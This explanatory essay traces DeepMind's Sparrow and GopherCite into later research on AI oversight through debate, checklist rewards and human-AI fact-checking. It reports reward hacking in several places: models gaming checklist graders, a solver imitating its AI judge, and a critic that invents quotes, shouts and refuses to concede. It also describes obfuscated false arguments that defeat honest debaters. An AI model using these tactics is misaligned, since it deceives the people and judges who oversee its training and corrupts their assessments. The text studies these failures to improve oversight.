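One of the tests, Winogender, checks which person a model matches a pronoun to in sentences like "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car." A bias score of 0 means the model is equally accurate whether the right answer fits a stereotype or contradicts it, and 1 means it always gives the stereotyped answer. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

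Another test, BBQ, includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right response is "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and accuracy fell from 87% to 65%. Much of the increase in the bias score came from the model guessing more often instead of saying "I don't know". The score depends on how often a model guesses as well as which way it guesses, so it can rise even if the guesses become no more stereotyped.

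### Dialogue as a way to judge AI

Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue partly because they expected to need it later for supervision. They thought judging subtle behaviour correctly takes a multi-step discussion, and gave an example from their own chat messages. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, "like you". Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and that the user was looking for a man, while "I'm clearly not a male".

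One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The first agreed and called the conversation pretty good. Then another researcher noticed that "clearly not a male" could suggest that Sparrow had some other gender. It took several researchers to see that Sparrow had followed the rule they started with but might have broken another.

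In this case people supplied the corrections, but Glaese and colleagues expected that capable dialogue agents could do the same for a rater. Debate is the adversarial version of this. The researchers thought supervision would also need people and agents to work out together what a statement means, and they left open how to combine this cooperation with debate.

DeepMind described Sparrow as progress in breadth, because it could cover many rules and topics. It did less for depth, which meant handling each of them carefully and correctly. To improve depth, DeepMind looked to multi-step reasoning that people can inspect, and to debate that helps raters notice broken rules.

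### Why DeepMind did not release Sparrow

DeepMind called Sparrow a research model and a proof of concept. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said the company had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He expected a future version to need many more rules, with a few general ones at the top and details for particular cases below. He also said DeepMind researchers should not decide the rules alone, and he wanted outside experts and members of the public to help write them.

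Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist whom VentureBeat also interviewed, doubted that fixed rules could keep up with changing norms or cover rare cases. He preferred systems that learn their rules and adjust them over time. Such systems might be more flexible, but people can read and dispute a written rule more easily than one a model has learned from examples.

### Written rules after Sparrow

Sparrow needed people to judge thousands of conversations. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described a way to give much of that work to AI. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies according to written principles. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and those choices replaced human judgements of harm in training the reward model. People still judged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues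 noted only "some commonality" with Sparrow's rules. Anthropic later acknowledged a direct influence in the constitution for its Claude models, which has a group of principles under the heading "Inspired By DeepMind's Sparrow Rules" (reproduced in Colwell, *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is Built?*).

Some newer methods use a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and a second model used them to score the answers during training. On a test of medical conversations, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings from 1 to 10. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than the tailored ones, much as Sparrow's general harm rule had done worse than its specific rules.

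Training on a checklist can also make a model worse at whatever the checklist leaves out. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the judges compared overall quality without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

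## 2023 to 2026: from cited evidence to training with debate

GopherCite and Sparrow both lacked the opponent that their creators hoped to add. After 2022, Irving and DeepMind worked on that problem separately. Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and became its chief scientist. In June 2026, researchers from the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It soon renamed itself Resolution, with Irving as cofounder and chief scientist.

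Irving explained part of the thinking behind Resolution in an interview that Tom Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026. A version of Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horrible racist poems. Irving said experiences like this made him doubt that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, let alone to systems more capable than people. Resolution therefore puts much of its effort into mathematical theory, which can describe such systems before anyone builds them.

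Work on judging AI answers continued at Google DeepMind in a team led by Rohin Shah. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the effort in amplified oversight was going into debate experiments. Sparrow author Rory Greig worked on the team's main studies of 2025 and 2026, and GopherCite author Vladimir Mikulik worked on the 2025 study.

### Debates with verified quotes

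The early evidence on debate was mixed. Glaese and colleagues had cited two 2022 experiments in which one- or two-turn debates about long reading passages did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In a 2023 experiment, debate helped when skilled people were debating but not when the language model GPT-4 was.

Many of these experiments, like GopherCite, used verbatim quotes from a source as evidence. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael described debates over stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge certified quotes from it. The judge therefore had some evidence that neither side could fake, as GopherCite's raters did. Unlike in GopherCite, an opponent could also quote the same source.

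It is hard to tell how much the arguing itself added. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to debate made judges about 4 percentage points more accurate. But judges did nearly as well, at 77%, when they read a separate case for each answer and neither side had seen the other's. Either the models weren't refuting each other properly or the judge got little from the refutations. This suggests that GopherCite might get much of the benefit its creators expected from debate by simply showing raters the best quote on each side.

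In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, with weaker language models as judges. On the reading tasks, a tool checked that the debaters' quotes appeared in the article. Debate helped most of the judges that could not see the article, but they did better still when they could read it. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

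Debate did help with a problem that matters more for training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer and argued for it, judges were much better at noticing the mistake if an opponent argued back than if they could only question the model. But with an opponent, judges were somewhat less accurate when the model was right. The researchers had only prompted the models to debate, so the results could not show what training would do.

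### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate rests on the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes had run at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems. One winning strategy was to make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many parts that neither debater knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could say there must be a mistake somewhere, but the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

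*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose, as a simplified example, that Alice submits a program with 100 functions and claims that it works because every function is correct, but one function has a bug that neither player can find. In the original game, her opponent, Bob, has to choose a function to challenge. If he picks at random, there is a 99% chance that the function is fine, and the judge sides with Alice.

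In the new game, Bob gives a probability that each function is correct, say 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, so Alice's argument no longer shows that the program works. To defend it, Alice must pick a function and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the two then debate that function. But Alice doesn't know where the bug is either. Any function she picks has about a 99% chance of being correct, just as Bob estimated, so on average she gains nothing.

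A true argument can also lose under the new rule. If all 100 functions are correct, Bob can still give each one 99%. Alice can then show only that any one number is off by one percentage point, although 100 such errors together are enough to defeat her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. For a program, she might provide enough overlapping tests that they are convincing together even if Bob doubts each one. If she can't find a stable argument, the game rejects her claim even if it is true. An honest Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not Alice's argument is stable, using about as much computation as she does.

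The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three additional authors found and fixed the error. The theorem also describes idealised players, and training real models to play the game may be harder. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou matched the rewards to the theory and trained language models on this kind of debate with reinforcement learning, but still reported failures.

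### Evidence helped raters, but explanations could mislead them

While the theorists worked on arguments with hidden flaws, another group at Google DeepMind returned to GopherCite's question of what to show a rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

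Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

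Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Each group of raters worked either unaided or with one of nine kinds of assistance. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those shown the search results and selected quotes were right 73.3% of the time, the only statistically significant improvement.

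Splitting the results by whether the AI's own verdict was right helps explain why. When it was right, showing search results and quotes raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters with this evidence scored 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence did not fix this. Many raters trusted the assistant too much despite seeing warnings that it could be misleading.

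One group saw a simple form of debate in which two AI write-ups argued for opposite verdicts. This prevented the overtrust but also removed the benefit, so raters did about as well as they had unaided. Neither write-up responded to the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

Jain and colleagues repeated the quotes condition with enough raters to take majority verdicts. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, individual unaided accuracy across the full set had risen to 82.7%, and quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

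These results support GopherCite's decision to show raters a genuine quote, but the two systems differed in ways that probably matter. Jain and colleagues' raters saw several pieces of evidence with web addresses and could do their own research, while GopherCite's raters had to rely on a single quote. The fact-checker also looked for evidence to assess a claim, rather than a quote that raters would find convincing. The study counts more heavily against another part of the 2022 plan, having AI agents explain themselves to help people judge, because an explanation can be useful when the agent is right and still do harm overall.

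Jain later led a larger study with similar concerns, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short rationale. The majority's overall accuracy was about the same with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). But on questions that the comparison model got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. Assisted raters were therefore less able to correct the AI's mistakes, which is the main reason to have people check it. The researchers caution that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

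### Training with an opponent

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that came closer to the original proposal because it used debate to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model could at the start of training, but the model soon overtook it.

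Each training game had three steps:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

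The same model plays both Alice and Bob, and each role provides about half of its training. For comparison, the researchers also trained one model without Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution, and another using the true answers instead of the judge. In the debate and Alice-only set-ups, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its solutions began to include remarks imitating the judge or Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

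With Bob in the game, accuracy rose more slowly but levelled off instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy that training lost by relying on the judge:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45.$$

That percentage is sensitive to small differences. If the peak with debate had been one point lower, the percentage would have been 23%. The figures also come from only four training runs with debate, three without, and one with the true answers. The judge's stability is stronger evidence for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured it by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 means they are no better than chance. This correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much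 longer with one. In practice, that could matter more than a two-point higher peak, because developers without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate also worked when the researchers prompted Alice to answer incorrectly. At first she followed the prompt, and in one case mentioned in her solution that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the prompt, because she could win more easily with correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues called this a relatively mild test, because a bad instruction is easier to overcome than a bad goal that a model has already learned.

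### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate gave Bob a reason to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every game, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They concluded that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a short limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

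Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and objected to trivial ambiguities in the problems. Most versions of Bob's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but Bob received a reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and late in training Bob rarely conceded.

The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now routinely invented quotes or accused Alice of misreading the problem, and often convinced the judge. Letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. But Alice's replies also used capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from a better standard of argument.

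DeepMind had built GopherCite's word-for-word check to prevent invented quotes. A similar check could confirm that any passage Bob quotes appears in Alice's solution or in the problem, but it wouldn't stop Bob from misdescribing the solution when paraphrasing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do not make this comparison with GopherCite.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argued that Bob doesn't need to be honest. As in the 2018 proposal, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's attacks only need to force Alice to write better first answers. They compared Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, but admitted that Bob's shouting fell short of this ideal.

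Brown-Cohen and Kenton also expect current AI models, rather than people as in 2022, to judge the training of the next generation, partly because a single task can now run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules. This makes the quality of the AI judge especially important, but another part of the August experiment raises doubts about that quality. The researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

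### Less favourable results

Other experiments in 2026 suggest that the benefits of debate depend heavily on the set-up. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which training with debate improved accuracy but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with invalid objections. They think their own result differs partly because their models still had more to learn about solving and criticising the problems.

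Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but choosing stronger critiques made almost no further difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in early tests that a critic who didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic. The two results may be compatible, since a critic may need to adapt when a model learns new ways to exploit the judge, and selecting among existing answers can't teach a model new ways to do that. Gould and colleagues suggested that they may not have pushed the models hard enough to see the benefit.

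Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles without training them. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In a later version that added mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they concluded that the judge must be above a certain ability level for debate to help. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that debate with human judges would have such a threshold.

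Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique was as useful as a longer exchange. This may reflect the limits of current models more than those of debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy still drops sharply after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.
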